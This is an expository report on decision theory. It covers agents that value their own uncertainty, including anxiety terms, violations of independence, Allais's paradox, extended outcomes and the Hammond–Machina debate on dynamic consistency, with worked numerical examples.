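# Dynamic consistency and reflective stability of agents that value their own uncertainty

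## What it means to value one's own uncertainty

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person or anything else that makes choices) ranks its options when it is unsure what they will bring. In the standard theory, only the possible results and their probabilities matter. Many agents also care about the time before they know the result. Of two patients with the same family history and the same odds, one may pay for a test today although no treatment depends on it, while the other puts it off for years. Some investors accept a lower return for peace of mind. *From Psychological to Perceptual Expected Utility Theory* (Caplin, 2011), a set of lecture slides, lists the feelings involved: anticipation of future pleasures, anxiety and dread, love of suspense, and curiosity. Economists express how much an agent values something as a number, its utility. In this report, the *uncertainty term* is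 the part of that number that depends on the agent's own beliefs, apart from the value of what finally happens.

The idea is old, but theorists mostly avoided it. One version of it is an intrinsic liking or dislike of risk. In *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered*, Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker (2004) trace this version through more than a century of economics and find only three earlier papers that gave it a proper theory of preference. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book founded modern utility theory, thought that nobody could state a "specific utility of gambling" without contradiction at the level of the book's axioms.

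### Lotteries, beliefs and trees

A *lottery* is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Its *expected utility* is the average of the outcomes' utilities, each weighted by its probability. If an agent's utility equals the amount of money it wins, a coin toss for 100 or nothing has an expected utility of 50.

The classical argument for ranking lotteries by an average is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which Levine (2026) states in *Math for AI safety* with four conditions. The agent can compare any two lotteries, its preferences contain no cycles, and small changes in probability don't abruptly reverse them. Its preferences also satisfy *independence*, which means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery never changes which one the agent prefers. An agent that meets all four conditions behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility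 function over outcomes.

Independence is the condition that matters most for uncertainty terms. Suppose an agent prefers a sure 4 to a coin toss for 10 or nothing. Now suppose the agent gets its chosen option only if a second coin lands heads, and gets 20 if it lands tails. Independence requires the agent to still prefer the 4, because the tails outcome is the same whichever option it chooses.

An agent's *belief state* is the set of probabilities it holds at a given time. The standard rule for revising them is Bayesian updating, which multiplies the old probability of each possibility by the probability of the new evidence if that possibility were true, then rescales the results to add up to one. For example, suppose a patient has a 20 per cent chance of an illness and takes a test that detects 90 per cent of cases and gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of healthy people. A positive result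 raises the probability of illness to about 69 per cent, and a negative one lowers it to about 3 per cent. The two new probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, average exactly 20 per cent. The average equals the old probability for any Bayesian and any signal, and *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) builds this property into its set-up. A Bayesian can therefore never expect news to move its belief in a particular direction, although it can expect to be less uncertain afterwards.

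A *decision tree* shows the order in which an agent makes choices and chance events occur, with payoffs at the ends of the branches. A plan specifies a choice for every point where the agent may have to make one. *Living with Risk* (Epstein, 2008) uses about the smallest tree in which feelings about the future can matter. The agent picks a menu of lotteries at date 0 and one lottery from that menu at date 1, and the lottery pays out at date 2. As Epstein points out, a standard expected-utility maximiser is indifferent to when a risk resolves. If the money arrives next year either way, it values a bet on a coin tossed today the same as a bet on a coin tossed next year. An agent with an uncertainty term may rank the two bets differently, because the later toss means a year of not knowing the outcome.

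### The general form

In its simplest version, such an agent values an option at

$$U = \mathbb{E}[x] - k\,A(q),$$

where $x$ is the payoff, $q$ is the belief state the agent holds while it waits, $A$ turns that belief state into a number, and the weight $k$ sets how much the number counts. If the wait stretches over several dates, the agent adds up the costs it expects at each of them.

The model's predictions depend on $A$, which must be restricted in some way. Diecidue and colleagues warn that if the disutility of facing a gamble can be any function of the gamble, the model can reproduce almost any transitive pattern of preference, and so predicts almost nothing. Three choices of $A$ recur in the literature, and they describe rather different agents.

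**Entropy.** Here $A(q) = -\sum_i q_i \ln q_i$, where $q_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th possibility. The value is zero when the agent is certain, and with two possibilities it peaks at about 0.69 when they are equally likely. *Utility of gambling II* (Luce, Ng and colleagues, 2008) derives a representation of this general kind, a weighted utility term plus an entropy term, from conditions on preferences. However, entropy does not depend on the stakes, so a coin toss has the same entropy whether a fortune or a penny is at stake. *A decision model based on expected utility, entropy and variance* (Brito, 2019) compares two securities that each pay between 1 and 5. Both have a mean of 3 and an entropy of 1.47, but the second puts more probability on the extremes, so its variance is 1.8 rather than 1.2. An agent that values money at face value and otherwise considers only entropy is indifferent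 between them. Brito therefore proposes a criterion that penalises both entropy and variance.

**Variance.** Here $A(q)$ is the average squared distance of the payoff from its mean. The size of the stakes now matters, since doubling every payoff quadruples the variance. But good surprises count as much as bad ones. Suppose an agent with a weight of 0.05 chooses between a sure 10 and a coin toss for 10 or 60. The toss has a mean of 35 and a variance of 625, so the agent subtracts 31.25 and values it at 3.75. It takes the sure 10, even though the toss could never pay less. Diecidue and colleagues argue that the problem is not specific to this formula, because a utility of gambling almost unavoidably violates either transitivity or dominance, the principle that an agent should not reject an option that pays at least as much in every case and more in some. The choice looks like a plain error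 if the options deliver only money, but less clearly so if the toss also gives the agent a bad night.

With the same weight, a variance term violates independence over money. The agent values the sure 4 from the earlier example at 4 and the toss for 10 or nothing at 3.75 (a mean of 5, less 0.05 times the variance of 25), so it prefers the sure 4. When each is mixed evenly with a sure 20, the values become 8.8 and about 9.06, so the agent now prefers the mixture with the toss. The shared 20 changes the preference because variance depends on the whole lottery, and the toss's mean of 5 is closer to 20 than the sure 4 is.

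**The probability of a bad outcome.** Here $A(q)$ is the probability of some disaster, or a function of that probability. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) gives an example called "Anxiety", in which the agent loses utility in proportion to the square of the probability it gives to disaster. The agent computes this probability as a running average of its experience rather than by Bayes's rule. If the loss were proportional to the probability itself, news could not change a Bayesian agent's loss on average, because its expected new belief equals its old one. This third kind of $A$ measures dread more than uncertainty, because it is highest when the disaster is certain.

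The two patients view a test differently because they have different $A$. Suppose the odds of illness are even and the test would show for certain whether the patient is ill. Entropy would fall from 0.69 to zero whatever the result, so the patient who minds entropy wants the test. The squared probability of illness is 0.25 before the test and either 0 or 1 after it, which averages 0.5, so the patient who minds the squared probability expects the test to make things worse.

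The term can also be positive. In *Randomization, Surprise, and Adversarial Forecasters* (Corrao, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2026), a sports fan gets 1 if the favoured team wins and −1 if it loses, plus a weight times the variance of the result. If the weight is at most one half, the fan most prefers a certain win. At a weight of 1, the fan most prefers a match that the team has a 75 per cent chance of winning. *Suspense and Surprise* (Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, 2015) instead uses the variance of the audience's beliefs in the next period, and defines a period as more suspenseful when that variance is higher. A match whose result arrives only next year may therefore be very uncertain but offer no suspense tonight.

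### Anxiety, risk aversion and other neighbours

An uncertainty term is different from ordinary risk aversion, though the two are easily confused. In the standard theory, risk aversion comes from curved utility over money, meaning that each further unit adds less utility than the one before. If utility is the square root of money, a coin toss for 100 or nothing has an expected utility of 5, the same as a sure 25, so the agent would sell the toss for anything above 25. The agent still satisfies independence, because it takes a plain average of utility over outcomes.

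*Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (Caplin and Leahy, 2001), from which most of the later economics of anxiety descends, uses time to distinguish anxiety from risk aversion. An agent experiences anxiety before the outcome, whereas risk aversion is static and concerns how the agent ranks lotteries, whether or not there is a wait. If the interval between commitment and result shrinks to nothing, the square-root agent will still sell the toss for 26, but an agent who objected only to the waiting will no longer object. Epstein makes a similar point by treating the time one must live with a risk as part of the risk itself, so that the agent chooses among bundles of mean, variance and time. On this view, caring about time is no stranger than caring about mean or variance.

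Terminology varies between papers. Eisenbach and Schmalz (2013), in *Anxiety in the Face of Risk*, call an agent "anxious" if it is more risk averse about imminent risks than about distant ones. Their definition describes how risk aversion depends on when the risk occurs and includes no separate disutility from waiting.

Another related attitude is ambiguity aversion, the economists' term for a dislike of unknown probabilities. In the best-known example, due to Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to back. An agent with an uncertainty term need not share that preference. If it gives even odds to red in both urns, the entropy and the variance of its winnings are the same for both bets. It dislikes not knowing the result, even when the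 probabilities are known, as with a fair coin.

An agent's attitude to its own uncertainty is harder to separate from the practical usefulness of information. Frankel and Kamenica define the cost of uncertainty for a given decision as what the agent could expect to earn if it learned the truth before acting, minus what it can expect from its best action now. This definition does not involve the agent's feelings about uncertainty, but it leads to the same formulas. For someone who has to guess a number and loses the square of the error, the practical cost of not knowing is exactly the variance. They also prove that every concave function of beliefs that is zero at certainty is the practical cost of uncertainty in some decision problem (a function is concave if its value at an average of beliefs is never below the average of its values). Entropy and variance both qualify, but the squared probability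 of disaster does not. So an observer who sees only that an agent pays for news, and how much, may be unable to tell whether it dislikes uncertainty itself or has a decision to make. To find out, the observer has to remove the decisions. For example, a patient who buys a test result that no treatment depends on is paying for the state of knowing.

Levine describes the same divide between two mathematical models of an agent. The expected-utility maximiser values information only because it improves planning. The "active predictor", a model from theoretical neuroscience, scores its plans partly by how much it expects to learn about the hidden state of the world. That quantity equals the expected fall in entropy, so the active predictor's objective includes an uncertainty term.

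### The delayed gamble

A small example with two dates is enough to test what such a term does to an agent. At date 2, the agent chooses between a sure 10 and a fair coin toss that pays 24 or nothing. The toss has a mean of 12 and a variance of 144, and both the toss and the payment immediately follow the choice. The agent values money at face value, which rules out ordinary risk aversion, and it knows all the probabilities, which rules out ambiguity.

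At date 1 the agent has nothing to do but wait, and the waiting has a price: 0.05 times the variance of the payoff it then expects. Seen from date 1, the value of its prospects is

$$U_1 = \mathbb{E}_1[x] - 0.05\,\mathrm{Var}_1[x],$$

where the subscripts mark the beliefs it holds at date 1. Those beliefs include a forecast of its own behaviour. An agent sure that it will take the 10 faces a variance of zero, and one sure that it will toss the coin faces 144. If it thinks itself equally likely to do either, the variance is 73. What it suffers today therefore depends on what it thinks it will choose tomorrow, and by the time it chooses, today's anxiety is over.

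Caplin and Leahy showed that anticipatory feelings can make an agent's preferences inconsistent over time. This raises the question of whether the agent in the gamble will still follow, at date 2, the plan it preferred at date 1. If it won't, can a trader who understands the agent sell it a series of deals that are each acceptable when offered but together leave it surely worse off? And would the agent keep the term if it could rewrite its own goals?

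## Whether anxiety belongs in the description of an outcome

At date 1 of the delayed gamble, a plan to take the sure 10 is worth 10 to the agent, and a plan to toss the coin is worth 12 less 7.2 of anxiety, or 4.8. Now suppose the choice counts with a probability of only 10 per cent, and otherwise the agent gets 50 whatever it has chosen. The agent switches to the toss, which violates independence, just as the variance-minding agent did with the sure 4 and the toss for 10 or nothing. A plan to take the 10 now has a mean of 46 and a variance of 144, so it is worth 38.8. A plan to toss has a mean of 46.2 and a variance of 144.36, so it is worth about 38.98. Nearly all the anxiety comes from the chance of missing the 50, which the agent faces under either plan. The toss adds 0.2 to the mean and less than 0.02 to the anxiety.

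*Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2015) quotes the usual defence of independence from the economist Paul Samuelson, who argued in 1952 that a coin cannot land both heads and tails, so a choice between two prizes for heads has no reason to depend on the prizes for tails. The philosopher John Broome asked how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does. Even if the 50 never arrives, the possibility of it makes the actual outcome worse for an anxious agent, because the agent spent the day before worrying about missing it.

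The repair is to count that day as part of the outcome. An *extended outcome* describes a result together with the agent's states of mind on the way to it, which here means an amount of money and an amount of anxiety the day before. Let its value be the money minus the anxiety. Taken alone, the sure 10 is 10 after a calm day, worth 10. In the version with the 50, it becomes 10 after an anxious day, worth 2.8, and the other possibility is 50 after the same anxious day, worth 42.8. Their weighted average is again 38.8. The agent now maximises a plain average of utility over outcomes. It also doesn't violate independence, because the calm 10 it preferred at the start is not part of the later choice.

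Caplin and Leahy's theory of anticipatory feelings includes those feelings in the description of an outcome. *Risk in a simple temporal framework for expected utility theory* (Pope and Selten, 2010) describes their model as follows. The agent has a state of mind in each of two periods, and its state of mind in the first depends on its circumstances then and its beliefs about the second. Independence, which both papers call the substitution axiom, applies to lotteries over pairs of states of mind. Under a second axiom, the agent's preferences depend only on the probabilities of the states in each period, not on how first-period and second-period states are paired. Together the axioms yield a utility that is the sum of one term for each period. The utility of the delayed gamble has that form, with minus the anxiety as the date 1 term and the money as the date 2 term.

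*Separability* is the requirement that the value of an outcome should not depend on what might have happened instead. In 1981 the economist Mark Machina, a leading defender of preferences that violate independence, wanted to distinguish outcomes only by their physically observable features, as Faria (2016) reports in *Time, Hope, and Independence*. But in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, which answers Peter Hammond's argument for expected utility, Machina (1989) conceded that separability may be rational if consequences include the relevant emotions. This concession makes little practical difference to critics of independence, since an economist who can observe only the money will still see people violate independence.

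### Allais's choices, with plain and extended outcomes

The best-known challenge to independence is a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In Faria's version, the first choice is between options *a* and *b* in the table below, and the second is between *c* and *d*. The prizes are in millions of pounds.

| Option | 89% | 10% | 1% | Expected utility of money | Entropy | Value with anxiety |
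|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| *b* | 1 | 5 | 0 | 104 | 0.38 | 96.4 |
| *c* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 0.35 | 4.1 |
| *d* | 0 | 5 | 0 | 15 | 0.33 | 8.5 |

Many people choose *a* and then *d*. They take the certain million in the first choice, but once nothing is certain they go for the five. If outcomes are amounts of money and nothing else, no utility function $u$ allows this. Preferring *a* to *b* means that $u(1) > 0.89\,u(1) + 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0)$, which simplifies to

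$$0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0).$$

Preferring *d* to *c* means that $0.90\,u(0) + 0.10\,u(5) > 0.89\,u(0) + 0.11\,u(1)$, which simplifies to the same inequality reversed. This follows from independence, which implies that the agent should ignore the 89 per cent column because the two options in each pair have the same outcome there. Without that column, *a* is identical to *c* and *b* to *d*.

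Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory contains a version of independence called the sure-thing principle, made Allais's choices himself when he first saw the problem. He then convinced himself that he had made an error. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, by Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, examines his reasoning in detail.

An agent with an uncertainty term can make the same choices without any error. Suppose the draw takes place a week after the choice, and the wait lowers the agent's utility by 20 times the entropy of its beliefs about the prize. Let the utilities of nothing, one million and five million be 0, 100 and 150. On money alone, the agent would take *b* (see the table's fourth column of figures). Anxiety lowers the value of *b* by 7.6 and leaves *a* unchanged, so the agent takes *a* instead. In the second pair, the agent is about equally anxious either way, so it takes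 the gamble that is better on money alone. The agent makes these choices whenever the weight on entropy is above about 10.5.

With extended outcomes, the 89 per cent column is no longer the same for *a* and *b*. Under *a* the agent gets a million after a calm week, worth 100, and under *b* it gets a million after an anxious week, worth 92.4. The agent therefore has a reason to consider the column, and independence permits it to do so.

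Regret could also explain the choice of *a*, and Bradley and Stefánsson favour this explanation. Ending up with nothing is worse for someone who could have had a large sum for certain. Regret comes after the draw and anxiety before it, so if the draw follows the choice at once, an agent that minds only the waiting should take *b*, while one that fears regret should still take *a*.

### Whether finer outcomes can excuse anything

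Samuelson warned in 1952 that if a theorist answers every violation of an axiom by describing the outcomes in more detail, critics may call the theory "irrefutable and meaningless". Such redescription can accommodate almost any pattern of choice. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, imagines an investor who prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. Splitting "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" turns the cycle into a ranking, with the first at the top and the second at the bottom. The same relabelling removes any other cycle. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, adds that an observer can attribute any probabilities to the agent if outcomes are as fine as possible and nothing outside the theory constrains their utilities.

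Broome's 1991 answer is a rule he calls *individuation by justifiers*. A theorist should split an outcome in two exactly when some difference between the two versions could justify a preference for one of them. In his example, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to climbing mountains, but would choose the mountains over staying at home because refusing them would be cowardly. Staying at home as a coward is worse than staying at home, so the rule lets Maurice split the outcome, and his preferences are no longer cyclic. Where no such difference exists, rationality requires indifference between the two versions.

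Anxiety seems to pass this test easily, since it is reasonable to prefer a million after a calm week to a million after a week of dread. But Filipović doubts that the rule gives clear answers about feelings in general. Suppose Maurice would feel silly turning down the mountains and then watching a documentary about them. It is unclear whether that feeling is a justifier and, if it is, why the hatred Herb feels at the thought of Fiat shares offered next to Volkswagen's is not. Broome would need a list of rationally permitted feelings, which consistency alone cannot supply. Filipović argues that any outside limit on splitting brings in such substantive judgements, which must come from a theory other than decision theory. A limit that defers entirely to the agent's interests would allow Herb's hatred as a justifier.

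"I do not like it" is a poor justification for a choice when the choice is the only evidence of the dislike. This objection is much weaker when there is other evidence of the feeling. Caplin and Leahy treat states of mind as quantities that could, in principle, be measured physiologically. An uncertainty term with a fixed formula and a fixed weight is also easy to refute. The theory predicts that the agent in the table will switch to *b* if the draw is immediate, and will be willing to give up as much as 7.6 units of utility to have *b*'s draw moved forward by a week. If the agent does neither, the theory is wrong about that agent. Diecidue and colleagues' warning about unrestricted utilities of gambling therefore applies to theorists who choose the formula after seeing the choices.

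### Properties of a whole gamble

Faria objects to finer outcomes because writing "certainty" or "hope" into each one separately misrepresents a relation between outcomes as a part of each. Certainty is a property of a whole gamble. Option *a* has it because it pays the same in every column, and no single payment of a million could have it alone. Hope also depends on more than one possible outcome. In one of Faria's examples, a woman on holiday has left her car in a car park without checking the price. The fee will not change and no other decision depends on it, but she would rather find out later, because until then she can hope it will be small.

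Broome replies that the relation's effects occur within the individual outcomes. Beliefs about other states of the world cause people's feelings, but the feelings occur in the state that comes about. This is convincing for the delayed gamble. The anxious day has happened by the time the coin lands, so it is part of both the history that ends in 24 and the history that ends in 0.

Adding to the description of the outcome is less convincing when the agent values the chances themselves rather than a feeling about them. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients with equal claims to it. Many people think the hospital should draw lots, although one patient will go without either way and the loser may feel no better for having had a chance. *How Valuable are Chances?* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2015) describes a mountaineer for whom a climb without danger is hardly worth making. She enjoys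 the excitement, but an equally exciting simulation would not satisfy her, because she values facing the risk itself. One could call the dangerous mountain "worthwhile" and the safe one "worthless", and the axiom would hold again, but only formally, since the labels would still depend on the danger without mentioning it.

Their own proposal is to include the chances explicitly, by pairing each possible world with the objective probabilities that held in it. A theorem motivates this. Suppose an agent's confidence matches the objective chances whenever it knows them, and that once it knows whether something happened, it doesn't care how likely that was. Then, given the standard axioms of probability and desirability, it must value every lottery at the probability-weighted average of the values of its prizes. So if an agent's confidence matches the known chances but it doesn't value every lottery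 this way, it must care about chances even after it knows what happened.

Broome thinks an outcome can have properties that concern what might have been. For example, a wooden ship that rots on the seabed without ever burning was still inflammable. Faria notes that Broome later stopped treating the fair lottery this way. The case for an uncertainty term doesn't rely on this argument, because the term depends on what the agent believed at a certain date, and that belief is an actual event in the agent's history even if the agent feels nothing while holding it.

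Buchak's reply to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew shows how badly the repair can work when no such event exists. Her agents give extra weight to the worse results of a gamble, and Pettigrew found a consistent way to redescribe them as maximisers of expected utility over finer outcomes. In one example, four results originally worth 3, 5, 5 and 6 get new values of 5.1, 5.5, 5.5 and 2.4, so the originally best result ranks last. Subtracting 3 from all the original utilities should make no difference, but it moves that result above the originally worst one. Buchak concludes that the new numbers correspond to no recognisable feature of the agent's preferences. Including anxiety works better because it lowers every result of a given gamble by the same amount, which preserves their order and the differences between them. The toss's values of 24 and 0, for example, become 16.8 and −7.2.

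Faria has a technical objection that does apply to anxiety. Savage's proof that a rational agent maximises expected utility assumes that for every outcome there is some act that delivers it in every state of the world. The outcome "10 after a day with 7.2 of anxiety" occurs in the version of the gamble with the extra 50, but no act could deliver it for certain, because an agent certain of getting 10 would not have been anxious. Broome acknowledges the problem but replies that the assumption is used in the proof and doesn't follow from the expected-utility formula, so the formula may be right even if the assumption is false. He expects that a proof without the assumption exists, but Faria points out that he doesn't give one. Another possible reply is to ask the agent for preferences about impossible options. The philosopher James Dreier holds that people can have preferences between things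 they could never choose, and Filipović concedes this point.

Faria also worries that the repair misplaces the difference between two people. If one of them sees "a million with certainty" where the other sees only "a million", they could have the same utility function and still choose differently, although their disagreement is surely about what they value. But the theorist can describe both people's options with the same extended outcomes and give the calm one a smaller weight on anxiety. Faria doesn't claim to have refuted the repair. She thinks models that represent time explicitly, such as the one by David Kreps and Evan Porteus, do better when hope is involved.

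### Feelings before the result

Robin Pope has argued since the 1980s that expected utility theory neglects what happens to people between a choice and its result. She distinguishes primary satisfactions, which come from an outcome regardless of how likely it was, from secondary ones, which depend on what the person knows about the future and when they know it. The secondary effects include hope, fear, and being unable to promise to repay a loan while one's income is uncertain. In Pope's view, these effects undermine the substitution axiom.

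Pope and Selten's main example is a patient with a rare nerve disease. Without treatment, he has a 45 per cent chance of going blind after 50 months, a 45 per cent chance of losing his sense of balance completely, and a 10 per cent chance of escaping both. Treatment would rule out the loss of balance but raise the risk of blindness to 90 per cent. Either way, he will learn the outcome after 46 months. He thinks blindness is slightly worse, so he would prefer a hypothetical 90 per cent risk of losing his balance to a 90 per cent risk of blindness. No treatment is an even mixture of those two gambles, so the axiom requires him to prefer it to treatment. Yet he might reasonably choose treatment in order to know which disability to prepare for, since he could then start learning Braille.

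Adding an entropy term to the utility reproduces his choice. Suppose blindness has a utility of −100, loss of balance −95, and the wait −10 times the entropy. Treatment is then worth about −93.3, the unavailable gamble −88.8, and no treatment −97.2. No treatment is a mixture of the other two gambles but ranks below both, which violates independence if outcomes are only states of health. If outcomes also include the 46 months of waiting, no treatment is no longer a mixture of the other two, because the wait lowers utility by 9.5 without treatment and by 3.3 under either of the others. Independence is then not violated. Pope and Selten accept that, for this reason, their example no longer counts against Caplin and Leahy.

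Pope and Selten do not accept the axiom, however. They have two objections to applying it to states of mind, apart from a separate complaint about gambles that are almost certain. The first is that the weights in a mixture have no clear meaning. If they are probabilities, the agent must learn at some date which part of the mixture it has got, and the axiom doesn't include that date. The second is that most lotteries over states of mind are impossible. A person's feeling before the result must be the same whatever the result is, so an agent that minds variance cannot have a calm day followed by a coin toss for 24 or 0. Pope and Selten see no reason why a rational person should have preferences about such an impossible combination.

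Their second point stands, and it is the same problem as Savage's impossible acts. Adding an earlier date to the model answers the first point. Suppose a coin flip at breakfast on date 1 decides whether the agent will get the sure 10 or the toss. The agent then has an even chance of a calm day worth 10 or an anxious day worth 4.8. The weights are now ordinary probabilities, the uncertainty about which day it will be resolves at breakfast, and the mixture is worth 7.4.

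Pope and Selten's alternative, the Stages of Knowledge Ahead Theory, requires the modeller to list every satisfaction and dissatisfaction at each stage of knowledge, but deliberately leaves open how to combine them. Because it allows any method of combination, it rules out very few choices, so the charge of emptiness applies to it at least as much as to Caplin and Leahy's framework.

Caplin and Leahy reply to Pope that the larger set of outcomes restores the substitution axiom unless there is an endless regress of feelings about feelings. In the breakfast coin example, a regress could begin if the agent is also anxious the night before about which kind of day it will have. Suppose this anxiety again lowers the value by 0.05 times the variance. The two days are worth 10 and 4.8, so the variance is 6.76 and the reduction is about 0.34. Mixing the days has again changed the agent's feelings,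 so the axiom fails if outcomes record only the day's anxiety and the money. Adding the night's anxiety to the outcome restores the axiom, but it fails again if the agent also worries about the night. The additions end if there is a first date on which the agent can have such feelings. In the delayed gamble that is date 1, so one extension is enough.

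## Hammond's argument for expected utility and Machina's reply

Counting anxiety as part of an outcome makes the agent's preferences consistent with independence, but it gives no reason to accept independence. Samuelson's defence relied on the intuition that a coin cannot land both ways. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond argued from behaviour instead. He proved that an agent must satisfy independence if it meets a few conditions on how it makes choices in sequence.

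### From trees to independence

Hammond considers a rule that specifies one or more acceptable moves at each choice point of a decision tree. He places three requirements on it.

The rule must have an *unrestricted domain*, covering every finite tree that can be built from a given set of consequences, as long as each chance branch has a positive probability. It must be *consistent in subtrees*, so that at each choice point the agent does what it would do if the part of the tree still ahead were the whole tree. Finally, *only consequences matter*. If two trees make the same lotteries over consequences attainable, acceptable behaviour leads to the same lotteries in both, even if the trees are structured differently. Hammond opened his paper by calling the idea that consequences determine the value of acts "almost unquestioned", and Levi (2012) quotes this remark at the start of *Consequentialism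 and sequential choice*.

Together, the last two requirements imply *tree consequentialism*, the condition that choice at a point in a tree depends only on the consequences still reachable, not on the path taken or on branches that did not occur. Economists often call this "consequentialism", but it is different from the ethical doctrine of that name.

To derive independence, take any three lotteries $\lambda$, $\mu$ and $\nu$ and a probability $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent chooses $\lambda$ when its only options are $\lambda$ and $\mu$.

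1. Build a two-stage tree. Chance moves first. With probability $\alpha$ the agent reaches a choice between $\lambda$ and $\mu$, and otherwise it gets $\nu$. The unrestricted domain guarantees that the rule covers this tree.
2. From the choice point onwards, the tree is identical to the plain choice. By consistency in subtrees, the agent takes $\lambda$ there.
3. Seen from the start, this behaviour produces the lottery $\alpha\lambda + (1-\alpha)\nu$. The only other attainable lottery was $\alpha\mu + (1-\alpha)\nu$.
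4. Build another tree with a single choice between those two mixtures. It makes the same lotteries attainable, so, because only consequences matter, the agent takes $\alpha\lambda + (1-\alpha)\nu$ here too.

An agent that prefers $\lambda$ to $\mu$ must therefore prefer the mixture with $\lambda$ to the mixture with $\mu$. If both moves are acceptable in the plain choice, the same steps show that both are acceptable in the last tree. Hammond used other trees to show that the agent's preferences are complete and free of cycles. If we also assume that small changes in probability do not abruptly alter what is acceptable, the agent maximises expected utility.

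The agent that subtracts 0.05 times the variance of its winnings from their expected value cannot meet these requirements. Suppose a coin pays 20 on tails, and on heads lets the agent choose between a sure 4 and a second toss for 10 or nothing. Before the first toss, the agent values the plan to toss again at about 9.06 and the plan to take the 4 at 8.8, so it prefers to toss again. After heads, if it evaluates its remaining options afresh, it takes the 4.

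The decision theorist Howard Raiffa had published an informal version of the argument in 1968, which Lotito retells in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. At 9 o'clock an agent draws a ball from an urn with 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An orange ball wins a fixed prize. A white ball wins a choice between a million dollars and a 10 in 11 chance of five million. Raiffa asked whether the choice after a white ball should depend on what the orange prize would have been. He also asked whether an agent announcing its choice at 8.55 should name a different option from the one it would choose at 9.05. Anyone who answers no to both questions is committed to independence, and so cannot make Allais's choices. The argument is attractive mainly because most people find both answers natural.

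### Avoiding regrettable consequences

Hammond has since restated the argument so that it appears to assume less. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022) starts from judgements about which of two consequences, if either, would be regrettable given that some event has happened. Hammond uses "regrettable" for a mistake that the agent could have foreseen, so bad luck after a sensible choice does not count. The painful feeling of regret does not count either, because he treats it as part of the description of a consequence. His example comes from Savage, who imagined a man buying a car for $2,134.56. The man is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85, because the difference seems trifling next to the price of the car, but then realises that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car.

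A set of such judgements is *prerational* if some rule of behaviour, defined on all finite trees, always produces results that we can explain as avoiding regrettable consequences. Hammond assumes only that such a rule exists, not that the agent follows it. He proves that one exists exactly when the judgements are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a strict form of Savage's sure-thing principle.

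Plans have almost no role in this version. Hammond grants that planned behaviour is typically inconsistent but regards this as irrelevant, because he defines behaviour at each choice point as the first move of whatever plan the agent makes on arriving there. Behaviour defined this way is dynamically consistent by construction. The variance-minding agent's problem is now that every rule of behaviour is regrettable either after heads or from the start, rather than that it changes its mind. It takes the 4 after heads because the toss would be regrettable there, but it then ends up with a lottery worth 8.8 when one worth 9.06 was attainable, which is regrettable from the start.

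Prerationality alone does not guarantee a utility function. Hammond describes an agent that always minimises the probability of one outcome and considers the probability of its favourite outcome only to break ties. This agent is prerational, although no single utility function represents its preferences. An agent can therefore be prerational if it puts avoiding one disaster above everything else, but not if it mildly dislikes variance.

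### Risk already borne

In his 1989 reply, Machina agrees that keeping to one's plans is important but rejects tree consequentialism. The charge that an agent like the one above is inconsistent assumes that, halfway through a tree, it treats the rest as a new problem and ignores the risks it has already faced. But an agent violates independence because the value it places on one branch depends on what the other branches contain. Machina sees no reason for this dependence to vanish after the coin lands if it was reasonable before. Lotito quotes him as saying that the risk is gone in the sense of "consumed (or 'borne')", rather than irrelevant.

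A comparison with food makes this less strange. Someone who likes variety and had fish for lunch may want meat for dinner. Lunch is over, but it would be odd to insist that they choose dinner as if it had never happened.

Formally, let $V$ be the function by which the agent ranks whole lotteries at the start. Suppose it had a probability $1-\alpha$ of receiving $\nu$, and this did not happen. It now ranks each remaining option $Z$ by

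$$V_\nu(Z) = V\big(\alpha Z + (1-\alpha)\nu\big).$$

The variance-minding agent keeps the missed prize in its calculation at the original probability, so after heads it still compares 9.06 with 8.8 and tosses as planned. The same reasoning works in every finite tree, because the agent always ranks complete plans with its original function. It answers yes to Raiffa's question about whether the choice may depend on the orange prize. Keeping a plan while violating independence closely resembles what the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute choice.

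### The mother and the second toss

Machina illustrates the reply with a mother who has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than give it directly to either. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then argues that his mother should toss again, because she has just said she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat. Machina expects her to tell him that he has had his chance.

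To see why Benjamin is wrong, suppose the mother values a procedure at $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is Abigail's overall chance of getting the treat. Giving it to either child outright is worth 0 and a fair toss is worth 0.25. If she followed tree consequentialism, she would ignore the toss that has already happened. Handing over the treat would be worth 0 and another toss 0.25, so she would toss again. The same comparison would apply after every toss, so neither child would ever get the treat.

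If she keeps the first toss in the calculation, Benjamin's proposal to toss again only when Abigail wins gives Abigail a chance of 1/4 and Benjamin 3/4, which is worth about 0.19. Bradley and Stefánsson also argue, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, that a second toss would raise the loser's overall chance to three-quarters and so spoil the fairness of the first. Always tossing twice and counting only the second result would be fair, but no better for her than a single toss.

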